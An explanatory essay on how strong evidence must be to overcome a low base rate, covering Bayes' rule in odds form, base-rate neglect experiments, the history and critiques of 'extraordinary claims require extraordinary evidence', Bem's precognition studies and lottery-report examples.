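# How strong the evidence for a specific mechanism must be to override a low base rate

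## What are base rates, priors and likelihood ratios?

A base rate measures how often something has happened before. Base rates matter most in arguments over events that have happened rarely or never. One person describes in detail how such an event could happen (human extinction through artificial intelligence, say), and another replies that things of this kind almost never occur. Both have offered evidence. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, combines the two kinds of evidence to show how strong the case for a particular mechanism must be to overcome a low base rate.

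### The terms

If 1 in 100 of a clinic's patients have a disease, the base rate of the disease is 1%, and the clinic's patients are the reference class, meaning the set of cases treated as comparable. Each patient also belongs to other classes, such as people of her age or people with her symptoms, and each class has its own base rate. In real cases, unlike in textbook exercises, one often has to choose which class to use, and for events without precedent this choice can be the hardest part of the problem.

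The prior is the probability of a claim before a given piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. A base rate, which comes from counting cases, often serves as the prior, but a prior is a judgement that may also rest on theory or anything else known at the time. "Prior" and "posterior" are relative to a particular piece of evidence, so the posterior after a blood test is the prior for the scan that follows.

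The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 20% is 1 to 4, and 1% is 1 to 99. When the probability is very small, the odds and the probability are almost equal.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means that the evidence is worthless for this purpose, however vivid it may be. In simple cases the likelihood ratio is the same thing as what statisticians call the Bayes factor. (When a claim could be true in many different ways, the Bayes factor averages over them.)

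In the dispute above, the sceptic's record supplies the prior. The detailed story is mechanism-specific evidence, meaning evidence about the causal steps that would lead to this particular outcome. It enters the calculation through the likelihood ratio.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

For a claim H and evidence E, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability as

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. The same rule holds for "not H". Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E), which is usually the awkward term, and leaves

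**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Suppose a disease has a prior of 1%, and a test for it comes out positive for 90% of people who have the disease and 9% of people who don't. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 10. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 10 gives posterior odds of 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. Counting people gives the same answer. Among 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive, while 9,900 are healthy and 891 of them test positive, so 90 of the 981 people who test positive are ill, or about 9%.

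The positive result was good evidence, since it raised the probability ninefold, but the prior was so low that the patient is probably still healthy. A second positive result with the same likelihood ratio would bring the odds that she is ill to 100 to 99, slightly better than even, if the two tests' errors are independent. If some harmless substance in her blood caused the first positive result, it will probably cause a second, so repeating the test adds much less than another factor of 10.

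Rearranging the rule gives the quantity that matters for the dispute:

**required likelihood ratio = target odds / prior odds**

The target is whatever probability someone wants to reach. For a prior of 1% and a target of 10%, the target odds are 1/9 and the prior odds 1/99, so the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 99/9, or 11. The medical test, at 10, falls just short. Much smaller priors give these figures:

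| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,100 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | about 11 million | about 100 million |

If the prior is a hundred times smaller, the evidence must be about a hundred times stronger. The target probability matters far less. In every row, raising the target from 10% to 50% multiplies the required evidence by 9, and raising it from 50% to 90% multiplies it by 9 again. So it matters much more whether the prior is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 million than whether the evidence should leave the probability at 10% or 90%.

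Several pieces of evidence together can greatly raise the probability in the bottom row, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Seven independent pieces, each with a ratio of 10, would raise it from 1 in 100 million to about 9%. This result depends heavily on the pieces being independent.

The formula also works backwards, from a change in probability to the strength of evidence needed to justify it. Moving from a prior of 1 in 10,000 to a probability of 10% implies having evidence that is about 1,100 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Readers can do the same calculation for a published estimate of the risk of extinction from AI if they know its starting point.

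### What counts as a large likelihood ratio

Few people know intuitively how strong the evidence is when the ratio is 1,100. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a scale that describes that strength in words, and later writers have adjusted it. Lee and Wagenmakers, for example, changed "substantial" to "moderate" because they thought the original word sounded too decisive, according to Statlect's *Jeffreys scale*.

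| Likelihood ratio | Jeffreys | Lee and Wagenmakers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to about 3 | Barely worth mentioning | Anecdotal |
| about 3 to 10 | Substantial | Moderate |
| 10 to about 30 | Strong | Strong |
| about 30 to 100 | Very strong | Very strong |
| over 100 | Decisive | Extreme |

Another version, by Kass and Raftery, is stricter and reserves "very strong" for ratios above 150. On all three scales, the top category starts at about the point where the ratios required for rare events begin. The scales grade the evidence without considering the prior, so "decisive" is misleading when the claim was very improbable to begin with. Evidence with a ratio of 100 raises a prior of 1% to about even odds, a prior of 1 in 10,000 to about 1%, and a prior of 1 in 100 million to about one in a million.

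The p-value, the usual measure of evidence in experimental science, is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect. Many fields conventionally accept a finding when the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value isn't a likelihood ratio, because it involves only one of the two hypotheses and counts results more extreme than the one that occurred, so 0.05 doesn't mean evidence of 20 to 1. Under reasonable assumptions about the size of the effect, a two-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a likelihood ratio between 2.5 and 3.4, which is at or near the bottom of Jeffreys' scale. If the prior odds are 1 to 10, meaning one hypothesis in eleven is true, a result at 0.05 leaves the odds at about 3 to 1 against the effect. Some researchers have suggested those prior odds for psychology experiments.

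A p-value and a likelihood ratio can favour opposite conclusions from the same data. If 200 tosses of a coin give 115 heads, the two-sided p-value for a fair coin is about 0.04, so a conventional test rejects fairness. But the likelihood ratio is about 1.2 in favour of the fair coin when the alternative is an unknown bias, with every value equally probable. If the alternative is instead a bias of exactly 57.5%, the proportion of heads observed, the ratio is almost 10 against fairness, but nobody had proposed that hypothesis before the tosses. A likelihood ratio is only as good as the account of what each hypothesis would have predicted, and a hypothesis that someone tailors to the data afterwards will always look well supported.

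*Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2016) gives an upper limit on the likelihood ratio that holds for a wide class of alternatives and depends only on the p-value. The limit is 1 / (−e × p × ln p), or about 2.5 at p = 0.05 and about 14 at p = 0.005. The paper also distinguishes the strength of evidence expected before an experiment from the strength of the evidence obtained. Before the data come in, the odds of a correct to an incorrect rejection are the test's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) divided by its rate of false alarms. With 80% power and a 5% rate of false alarms, the odds are 16 to 1. This figure is an average over all significant results, many of which have p-values far below 0.05. A result that only just reaches the threshold is among the weakest of these, with a ratio of about 3.

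Particle physicists require a much lower p-value, roughly 3 in 10 million, before they announce a discovery. The same formula gives a maximum likelihood ratio of about 80,000 for that p-value. A ratio that high would raise the probability of a claim with a prior of 1 in 10,000 to nearly 90%, but leave a claim with a prior of 1 in 100 million at less than 1 in 1,000.

### What people do with base rates

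Kahneman and Tversky (1973) argued in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that people mostly don't reason in anything like this way. On their account, people judge by representativeness, which is how closely a description resembles their image of a category, and overlook how common the category is.

Kahneman and Tversky's best-known test used short personality sketches. They told one group of 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a description of each, and that the group would see five of these descriptions, drawn at random. A second group of 86 got the same five descriptions but were told there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Half of each group estimated the probability that each man was an engineer, and the other half estimated the probability that he was a lawyer. Which question people answered made no difference, so Kahneman and Tversky pooled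 the answers and reported them all as probabilities of "engineer". One of the men, Jack, was a careful, conservative father of four who had no interest in politics and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

Nobody knows the exact likelihood ratio of Jack's hobbies, but the design doesn't require it. Both groups read the same sketch, so if they apply the rule, the likelihood ratio cancels when the second group's odds are divided by the first's. This leaves the ratio between the two prior odds, 7/3 divided by 3/7, which is 5.44. The second group's odds should therefore have been 5.44 times the first group's for every description. If the first group put the probability for a man at 50%, the second should have put it at about 84%.

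The average judgement was 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. The clearest case was "Dick", a married man of high ability, well liked by his colleagues, whose description Kahneman and Tversky had written to contain no clue to his profession. A worthless description has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the prior unchanged, at 30% or 70%, but the median answer was 50% in both groups. When asked about a man they knew nothing about, people correctly answered 30% and 70%. They could use the base rate, but ignored it once they had a description.

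Sceptics have the same worry about detailed accounts of unprecedented events. But Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) pointed out in *Presentation and Content* that the experiment's stated base rates are relevant only if the descriptions were drawn at random from the sample. In the original study, the experimenters had written the descriptions, mostly to fit a stereotype, so a participant who suspected this might have been right to ignore the 30 and the 70.

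Gigerenzer and colleagues reran the engineer-lawyer problem with 97 students in Constance. Half of them only read that the sampling was random. The other half watched the experimenter fold ten sheets, marked on the back with an E or an L in the stated proportions, and throw them into an urn, and then drew one themselves. The base rate moved the average judgement by 9.8 percentage points among students who only read about the sampling and by 17.3 points among those who saw it. For the description of Dick, the shifts were 1.2 and 17.8 points respectively. Even the second group fell well short of the roughly 28-point average shift that full use of Bayes' rule would have produced. In a follow-up, students estimated a football team's chance of winning from its season record and the half-time score, and their answers were indistinguishable from Bayesian ones.

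They also objected, on purely arithmetical grounds, that the prior should hardly matter when a description is extremely diagnostic. If 95% of engineers and 3% of lawyers would fit a sketch, the correct answers for the two groups are 98.7% and 93.1%, less than 6 points apart. With a weaker sketch that fits 70% of engineers and 40% of lawyers, the correct answers are 80.3% and 42.9%. So when the sketches are strong stereotypes, a small average difference between the groups is poor evidence that people neglected the prior. This objection seems right to a point, but it can't explain the result for Dick, whose description fitted both professions equally well.

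People also neglected the prior in a quite different task, reported in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating and real-world beliefs* (2022). Participants saw coloured beads drawn from a hidden box and, after each sample, estimated which of two boxes it was, with incentives for honest estimates. They tended to give recent samples too much weight relative to what they had already learned. The prior they neglected was their own earlier conclusion, so there is no question of whether the experimenter's percentages were relevant.

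Researchers disagree about how common the error is. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed the literature and concluded that people almost always use base rates to some extent, and use them more when the rates are reliable and more informative than the individual details. He also objected to the standard psychologists had used to judge the answers. An experimenter can state that there are 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, but base rates outside experiments are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable, so people may have good reason to give them little weight.

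## What does "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" ask for?

People who think an argument ignores the base rate often reply that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the maxim famous in *Broca's Brain* (1979), while discussing claims such as levitation and alien visitors. The geologist Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary". "Extraordinary claims" and "extraordinary evidence" can each mean several things, and Bayes' rule doesn't support every reading of the maxim.

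### From Hume to Sagan

The saying predates Sagan. In a 1975 letter to a parapsychology journal, the sociologist Marcello Truzzi asked for "extraordinary proof" of extraordinary claims. His example was that a witness who reports two men floating in the air needs more support than one who reports two men shaking hands. Truzzi later said that he had condensed the idea from David Hume, according to *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, a thread on ADS-L, the American Dialect Society's mailing list. In Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012), Daniel Loxton found a writer using nearly the same words against the Quakers in 1824, and another using them in a 1911 book that defended spirit photography.

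In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume thought that we trust witnesses only because experience has shown them to be mostly right. When a witness reports something that all other experience counts against, we have to weigh one body of experience against another. Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous than the event. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more likely that the person was lying or had been deceived than that the event had really happened.

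Bayes' rule gives almost the same test. Call the event M and the testimony T. The testimony makes M more probable than not only if

P(M) × P(T | M) > P(not M) × P(T | not M)

The left side can't be larger than P(M), since P(T | M) is at most 1. So for the report to make the event more likely than not, the event's prior probability must be greater than the probability that it didn't happen and was falsely reported. Hume stated this necessary condition in words.

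Pierre-Simon Laplace did the arithmetic. In Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), an urn contains 999 black balls and one white ball, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that someone has drawn the white one. The prior odds are 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the probability that the ball was white is 9/1008, or about 0.9%. If there are a million balls and only one is white, the probability falls to about 1 in 110,000, although the witness is exactly as reliable as before. (A report of a winning lottery number fares much better, because a mistaken witness would rarely pick that particular number.)

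Laplace thought that strong enough evidence could overcome a very low prior. He would not have believed a man who said that a hundred dice had all landed on the same face. If he had seen it himself, he would have accepted it after examining the circumstances and asking other people what they saw.

### What makes evidence extraordinary?

Under Bayes' rule, the evidence doesn't have to be of an unusual kind, because only its likelihood ratio matters. Some religious writers in the nineteenth century did read the phrase as requiring unusual evidence. Loxton quotes an author of 1895 who held that Christ backed his extraordinary claims with miraculous works. But ordinary evidence can be strong enough. In Hume's example, an Indian prince refused to believe the first reports of frost, and a bucket of water left outside on a January night in Moscow would have shown him that they were true.

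Deming agrees that there is no special category of evidence. He takes "extraordinary" to mean numerous, following Hume, who wrote that when experiences conflict we should subtract the smaller number from the larger. On Deming's account, if people have seen lead fall a million times, it would take a million and one observations to establish that lead can stay suspended in the air.

Counting like this can understate or overstate the strength of the evidence. Suppose a million pieces of lead have fallen and nobody knows anything else about lead. By Laplace's rule, if something has happened n times without exception, the probability that it will happen again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the probability that the next piece will float is about 1 in a million. Now suppose that piece seems to float, in a test so well controlled that it would mislead the observers only once in 100 million trials. That observation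 has a likelihood ratio of about 100 million, which brings the odds to about 100 to 1 in favour of floating. But a million reports from people who all watched the same conjuror are hardly stronger evidence than one report, since a single trick would explain them all.

Laplace also saw that a low prior can come from knowing a mechanism as well as from counting. He took history to be 5,000 years long and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. Here, knowing the mechanism makes an exception far less probable than the count alone suggests, though in other cases it could make one more probable.

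Bayes' rule supports a demand for a high likelihood ratio, which can come from one excellent observation or from several independent ones. Secular Frontier's *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* defines extraordinary evidence in nearly this way, as explanatory power high enough to offset a low prior. "Explanatory power" there means the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. That probability can't exceed 1, so it can't offset a low prior by itself. The definition works only because Secular Frontier also compares the claim with all its rivals together.

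The strength of the evidence therefore depends mostly on the denominator, the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. Suppose some evidence is certain to appear if a claim is true, but has a 70% chance of appearing if it is false. Its likelihood ratio is 1/0.7, or about 1.4, which would raise a prior of 1% to about 1.4%. The numerator is already at its maximum, so the ratio can rise only if the denominator falls. If the denominator were 7%, the ratio would be about 14, and if it were 0.01%, the ratio would be 10,000.

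People who defend a claim tend to focus on how well it explains the evidence, so they can easily overlook how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. For example, if an unprecedented event were really going to happen, we would expect a detailed and consistent account of how it would come about. But how much such an account should change anyone's mind depends on how often people produce equally good accounts of things that never happen.

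### What makes a claim extraordinary?

In Bayesian terms, an extraordinary claim is one with a very low prior probability, which Secular Frontier describes as far below 50% given the background information. People also call a claim extraordinary when it is merely strange or when they don't want it to be true. In those cases, the maxim gives no reason to ask for more evidence.

Some claims that sound strange are ordinary. An article from IAI, a philosophy site, gives the example that with nearly every breath we inhale about one molecule of the air that Julius Caesar breathed out as he died. This follows from the size of the atmosphere, the size of a breath and the long time that nitrogen stays in the air, which can all be looked up. Anyone who knows these facts should already think the claim probable, so it needs no special further evidence.

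Truzzi's own definition invites the confusion. He called something extraordinary when it is unexpected, and conceded that surprise depends on a person's experience. Priors also vary with what people know, but there is still a difference between having information that counts against a claim and never having thought about it. Hume drew a similar line. Frost wasn't contrary to the prince's experience, he wrote, because the prince had never been in a cold country, but it wasn't conformable to his experience either. Hume thought that this called for "pretty strong testimony", though not for as much as a miracle. (The prince's record of warm days was also a poor reference class for a Russian winter.)

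Unwelcome claims are a more common problem in everyday life. In the LessWrong post *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, So8res (2016) warns that people avoid ordinary conclusions by demanding extraordinary evidence for them, a habit known as motivated skepticism. A manager may not want to believe that a new employee is doing badly, but new employees often do badly, so one honest report from a colleague may be enough.

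A low prior may not be the only reason to invoke the maxim. In a discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, held that the maxim is for claims with an unusually low prior. The economist Robin Hanson replied that it is mainly for claims that people are unusually likely to make when the claims are false. In Bayes' rule, a low prior reduces the posterior odds, and so does a high probability that people would make the claim if it were false, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. But better methods can make such false claims less common, whereas they help with a low prior only by making stronger evidence possible.

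### Does the maxim protect orthodoxy?

Deming mainly objects that a rule with undefined terms lets people dismiss whatever they dislike. His scientific example is the 2007 hypothesis that a comet or asteroid struck North America about 12,900 years ago and caused a sudden cooling. Its supporters pointed to sediments of that age containing glass and carbon spherules, extra iridium and signs of widespread fires. Two critics, Pinter and Ishman, called the impact an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence, but Deming thinks the evidence was already significant.

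Calling the impact claim extraordinary doesn't settle the dispute, and Deming is right to object if the word replaces an argument. To use the maxim properly, the critics would have to say how improbable they considered such an impact before anyone looked at the sediments, and how often layers like these form without one. Their opponents could then dispute either number. Geologists can partly estimate the second by examining layers of other ages.

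Priors remain partly a matter of judgement even when people state them. The psychologist Marco Zorzi made this complaint in *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?* (2021), a discussion prompted by a paper reporting that honeybees can do arithmetic. He found the result interesting but not extraordinary, because his own theoretical work had suggested that basic number skills can emerge even in almost randomly wired neural networks. Another participant had proposed that journals put extraordinary claims in a special "Speculation" section, and Zorzi asked who would decide which claims belonged there.

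Bayes' rule can't remove this disagreement, but it does require both sides to respond to the evidence. Suppose one reviewer gives the honeybee claim a prior of 1 in 10 and another gives it 1 in 1,000. If they agree that the experiment has a likelihood ratio of 100, both should multiply their odds by 100, which takes the first to about 92% and the second to about 9%. They still disagree, but neither can say that the experiment shows nothing. A sceptic who calls a claim extraordinary and then refuses to update at all isn't applying the maxim.

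Deming's remedy is harder to accept. He would call a claim "extraordinary" only if a great many observations show its exact opposite. He argues that a heavier-than-air flying machine wasn't an extraordinary idea, because falling stones have no engines or wings. That seems right, though birds were a better comparison. But he also says that earlier failures count against cold fusion (nuclear fusion near room temperature) only if the apparatus and circumstances were identical in every respect. If one parameter is different, he considers the evidence to be one to zero in favour of the new result. No two experiments are identical in every respect, so by this standard no record of failure would ever count against anything. Similar cases do provide evidence, but it is hard to decide how similar they are.

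McMahon takes a more moderate position in a chapter also called *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* He thinks the maxim is a justified response to claims that are known to be highly improbable or that contradict well-supported science, but that its vagueness also allows irrational readings.

Critics also point out that many real discoveries once looked extraordinary. In an 1808 letter quoted on Skepticblog, Thomas Jefferson wanted "proofs proportioned to their difficulty" for reports of facts unlike anything in the known laws of nature. He was referring to reports of stones falling from the sky, which we now know does happen.

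Examples like this leave out all the strange claims that were false, which few people now remember. If 1,000 claims each have a prior of 1%, about 10 of them are true. A good study that gives a positive result for 90% of the true claims and 1% of the false ones will support about 9 true claims and 10 false ones. Anyone who believes all the positive results will be wrong about half the time. If researchers then run a second, independent study of the same quality on each claim that passed, about 8 true claims will pass again, and on average only 0.1 false ones. Waiting for the second study loses about one in ten of the real discoveries that passed the first and delays the others, but it prevents nearly all the mistakes.

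The objection is right that the maxim has a drawback, but mostly it just delays the acceptance of true claims, as long as people keep doing the studies. Sagan himself said that scientists should certainly pursue the extraordinary. Using a low prior as a reason not to look would be a mistake, because the prior can only rise if someone collects the evidence.

### Bem's experiments on precognition

In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem published *Feeling the Future* in a leading psychology journal. He reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants and claimed to have found precognition, meaning that future events had influenced what people did beforehand.

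Most of the experiments reversed the order of a standard procedure. In one, 100 students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture, 36 times each. The computer chose the picture's position at random only after each guess. When the picture was erotic, the students were right 53.1% of the time, against 50% expected by chance, with a one-sided p-value of 0.01. For all other pictures, they were right 49.8% of the time. In another experiment, 100 students saw a list of 48 words, wrote down the ones they could remember, and then practised 24 words that the computer picked at random from the list. They had remembered slightly more of the words they later practised. Eight of the nine experiments were significant at the 0.05 level on one-sided tests, and the average effect was small, at 0.22 standard deviations.

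In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* (2011), Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues replied by computing likelihood ratios for ten of Bem's tests, comparing chance with a standard alternative that allows for a wide range of effect sizes. Only one test gave substantial evidence for precognition on Jeffreys's scale, with a ratio of about 6. Three gave substantial evidence against it, and the other six gave only weak evidence either way. The experiment with the erotic pictures had a ratio of about 1.6, despite its p-value of 0.01.

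They also worked through an example with a prior of 1 in 100 billion billion. They argued that nobody knew of a mechanism for precognition and that casinos still make money, even though someone who could guess correctly 53.1% of the time would beat the house at roulette. With that prior, even a flawless experiment with a likelihood ratio of 19 leaves precognition almost as incredible as before.

Bem, Utts and Johnson (2011) objected to the likelihood ratios. The standard alternative hypothesis gave half its weight to effects larger than one standard deviation, so small observed effects gave it little support. Using an alternative that favoured small effects, they combined the nine experiments and obtained a ratio of about 13,700 in favour of precognition. Their criticism of the standard alternative is fair, since few defenders of precognition had ever predicted large effects.

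The effect of the new figure depends on the prior. Starting from 1 in 100 billion billion, a ratio of 13,700 leaves the probability at about 1 in 7 million billion. Starting from 1 in 10,000, it gives 58%, so a reader with that prior, who is quite sceptical by most standards, would now have to believe that precognition is more likely real than not. The extreme prior avoids this conclusion, but practically no experiment could ever change the mind of someone who held it, because the chance that a whole research programme is fraudulent or mistaken is surely greater than 1 in 100 billion billion.

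The more moderate sceptic has a better reply, which is that the ratio of 13,700 assumes sound methods. It compares precognition with pure chance, but the results could also come from flaws in how Bem collected, selected or analysed the data. The denominator has to include both possibilities:

P(results | no precognition) = P(flawed) × P(results | flawed) + P(sound) × P(results | sound)

Suppose there was a 10% chance of serious flaws, and that flawed methods would produce results this impressive half the time. The first term is then 5%. The second term is tiny, since chance alone would rarely produce such results, but the denominator is still at least 5%. The likelihood ratio therefore can't be more than 20, however small the p-values are. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the probability of precognition is at most about 0.2%. Flaws are about 500 times as probable an explanation as precognition.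 Hume wanted to compare a false report with a miracle in the same way.

There were specific reasons to suspect flaws. Wagenmakers and colleagues noted that Bem had tried several types of picture and found an effect for only one, and that he had once advised students to examine their data from every angle in search of something interesting. In the same year, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed in *False-Positive Psychology* that four common kinds of flexibility in collecting and analysing data could together raise the rate of false alarms from 5% to 61%.

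This also explains why adding similar studies didn't settle the question. Bem and three colleagues (2015) combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and reported a likelihood ratio of about 5 billion. If the experiments share a weakness, such as selective reporting, the true ratio is still no higher than that weakness allows. To raise the limit, researchers had to make such flaws less likely by fixing the sample size and the analysis before seeing any data.

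Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012) registered three attempts to repeat one of the word experiments, with 50 participants each, and found no effect. Galak and colleagues (2012) ran seven more experiments on word recall with 3,289 participants in total. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Kekecs and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the curtains in ten laboratories, after believers and sceptics had agreed on the method. Their 2,115 participants made almost 38,000 guesses about erotic pictures and were right 49.89% of the time.

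If the true rate were 53.1%, that many guesses would almost never produce a result so close to chance, because the gap is about twelve standard errors. A much weaker form of precognition could have gone undetected even in this study. But Bem's experiments, most of which had between 100 and 200 participants, would have been far too small to detect an effect that weak, so their positive results would still need another explanation.

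## Why can ordinary evidence establish very improbable things?

Most people believe a single newspaper report of last night's winning lottery number, although the odds against that number were millions to one. So if very improbable claims need very strong evidence, either these readers are careless or the report is much stronger evidence than it looks.

Richard Price, a Welsh minister and mathematician, used this kind of example against Hume. After Thomas Bayes died, Price prepared Bayes's essay on probability for publication and wrote roughly half of it. Stigler (2018) argues in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* that Price did this work to refute Hume on miracles, covertly when the essay came out in 1763 and openly in 1767.

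In his open reply, *Four Dissertations*, Price pointed out that nearly all common facts are extremely improbable until someone reports them. If officials draw all 50,000 tickets of a lottery one by one, there are 50,000 × 49,999 × 49,998 × … × 1 possible orders, yet an ordinary report convinces us of the order that came up. Price also imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine unusual stories, such as people being struck by lightning or women giving birth to triplets. A reader who rejects all nine because such events are rarer than the newspaper's mistakes will be wrong about six.

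The philosopher Victor Reppert makes the same complaint with a newspaper example. If we took Hume's theory literally, he argues, we should disbelieve an *Arizona Republic* report that he had won the lottery, because his chance of winning is smaller than the newspaper's rate of error.

### The arithmetic of a misprint

The likelihood ratio depends on the chance that the newspaper would print this particular false report. The newspaper's error rate covers every false report it might print, so it is the wrong figure to compare with the prior.

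Suppose a lottery has ten million possible numbers, and the newspaper misprints the winner once in 100 draws, with every wrong number equally likely. This morning it printed 4,297,083. If that number won, the chance of seeing it in print was 99%. If another number won, the newspaper must have made a mistake (1 in 100) and printed 4,297,083 out of about ten million wrong numbers, a chance of about 1 in a billion. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 990 million. The prior odds that 4,297,083 would win were about 1 to 10 million, so the posterior odds that it did are about 99 to 1.

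The size of the lottery makes no difference to this result. With N possible numbers and an error rate of e,

posterior odds = 1/(N − 1) × (1 − e)(N − 1)/e = (1 − e)/e

Making the lottery bigger lowers the prior, but it also makes a misprint less likely to produce this exact number, and the two effects cancel. Laplace got the same result for an urn with 1,000 numbers. If a witness who is wrong one time in ten announces number 79, the probability that 79 came up is 9/10.

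Price wrongly thought this was true of honest testimony in general. In one of his examples, someone draws a ball in the dark from a heap of 99 white balls and one black one, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that it was black. Price put the odds at 9 to 1 that the report was true, but the probability is only about 8%. The case works like Laplace's urn with a single white ball. With just two colours, a mistake always produces the same false report, so nothing cancels the low prior.

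A motive can have the same effect. Laplace supposed that the witness who reported number 79 had something to gain by announcing it, and would choose it in one of nine false reports instead of one of 999. The witness still gives a false report only one time in ten, but the likelihood ratio drops from about 9,000 to 81, and the probability that 79 was drawn drops from 90% to 7.5%.

### Craig's jackpot winner

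The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig rejects the maxim that extraordinary events require extraordinary evidence. In *Do Extraordinary Events Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, Craig (2018) recalls hearing on the news that a particular person in South Carolina had won a jackpot of more than a billion dollars, at odds of about 1 in 320 million. He believed it, and thinks he was right to, although an item on the evening news is neither enormous nor unusual evidence. He argues that sceptics equivocate on the word "extraordinary", and that the maxim is false if the word means enormous or unusual, but trivial if it means only that the evidence favours the claim.

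Craig is right that the evidence can be ordinary. But he also says that it need only be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, which is far too weak. Evidence that was twice as probable would leave the chance that this person had won at 1 in 160 million. Elsewhere in the same answer he says "much more probable", but to reach even odds, the evidence must be about 320 million times as probable if the claim is true. The news item can be that strong because a newsroom that got the winner wrong would hardly ever have named this particular person.

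Secular Frontier's *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 2* quotes Craig's earlier statement that the crucial quantity is the probability of having the evidence if the event had not occurred. That is correct, but it doesn't help him much with miracles. A newsroom has no more reason to invent one lottery winner than another, but people who invent or imagine miracles keep coming back to a few kinds of story, such as sudden cures and the dead returning to life. To apply the lottery example to a miracle, Craig would have to show that false reports of that kind of miracle are about as rare as false reports of one particular jackpot winner. Even Price accepted that marvellous stories tempt people to deceive, and that we are right to be wary of them.

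### Telling someone your name

In the post *Strong Evidence is Common*, Mark Xu describes telling someone his name. He guesses that the person would then have bet at 20 to 1 that Xu's driver's licence said "Mark Xu". The prior odds that a stranger has this name are, generously, 1 to a million, so his answer had a likelihood ratio of about 20 million. Xu thinks a Wikipedia page that names a country's capital is similarly strong evidence, and concludes that extraordinary evidence may be more common than people think.

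Some readers suspected a trick. One, Guy Srinivasan, suggested that the example tacitly assumes good faith. The listener is choosing between possible names and hardly considers that the speaker might be lying, because few people lie about their names. But people do lie about other things, such as theft. Suppose 1 in 10 employees has stolen from work, and a manager asks an employee about it. If every honest employee says no and so do 95% of the thieves, the answer "no" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.05 in favour of honesty. The manager learns almost nothing from it, even though it is as clear as Xu's answer.

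Marcello Herreshoff, another reader, pointed out that even the evidence for someone's name is limited. If 1 in 1,000 people is an identity thief with a perfectly forged licence, no licence can establish a person's identity with more than 99.9% confidence. It is often easy to raise a claim from one in a million to probable, but much harder to raise it from probable to nearly certain, because the few remaining alternatives would produce the same evidence.

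Hearing the name again adds little, just as repeating a medical test may add little, because an impostor who gives one guest at a party a false name will give the next guest the same one. In an example from Laplace, two witnesses who tell the truth 90% and 70% of the time both announce that number 2 was drawn from an urn of 100 numbers. If they choose their lies independently, they will rarely choose the same one, and the chance that the report is false is 1 in 2,080. The chance rises to 1 in 22 if they have agreed on which number to give whenever they both lie.

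Xu's claim about stock traders is less convincing. He says that evidence of 200 to 1 would make someone 50% sure of being in the top 1% of traders, and that such evidence might be easy to get. Bayes' rule requires only 99 to 1. But Satvik Beri, who works in data science, replied that a strategy that does well one year often gets only average results the next, because markets stay in one pattern for long periods. Two hundred profitable days in the same kind of market are therefore much weaker evidence than 200 independent successes. Xu answered that he hadn't said how large the returns would have to be or how long they would have to last. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the evidence is easy to get.

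Very high likelihood ratios also deserve some suspicion. A reviewer had used Xu's post to set aside certain trillion-to-1 arguments based on anthropic reasoning (reasoning from one's own place among all observers), arguing that everyday observation could supply equally strong evidence against them. Three and a half years later, the reviewer withdrew this argument. Genuine trillion-to-1 evidence should almost never turn up on both sides of a question, so if it seems to, someone has probably misread the evidence on at least one side.

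### Shuffled and unshuffled decks

Another commenter, Ronny Fernandez, may be right that really extraordinary claims usually have priors far below one in a million, but a lower prior needn't make a claim any harder to believe. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, imagines shuffling a pack of cards and dealing it face up in a row. There are 52 × 51 × 50 × ... × 1 possible orders, so each has a prior of about 1 in 10^68. Yet looking at the cards is enough to establish their order. As with the misprint, a misreading would almost certainly have produced a different order from the one seen.

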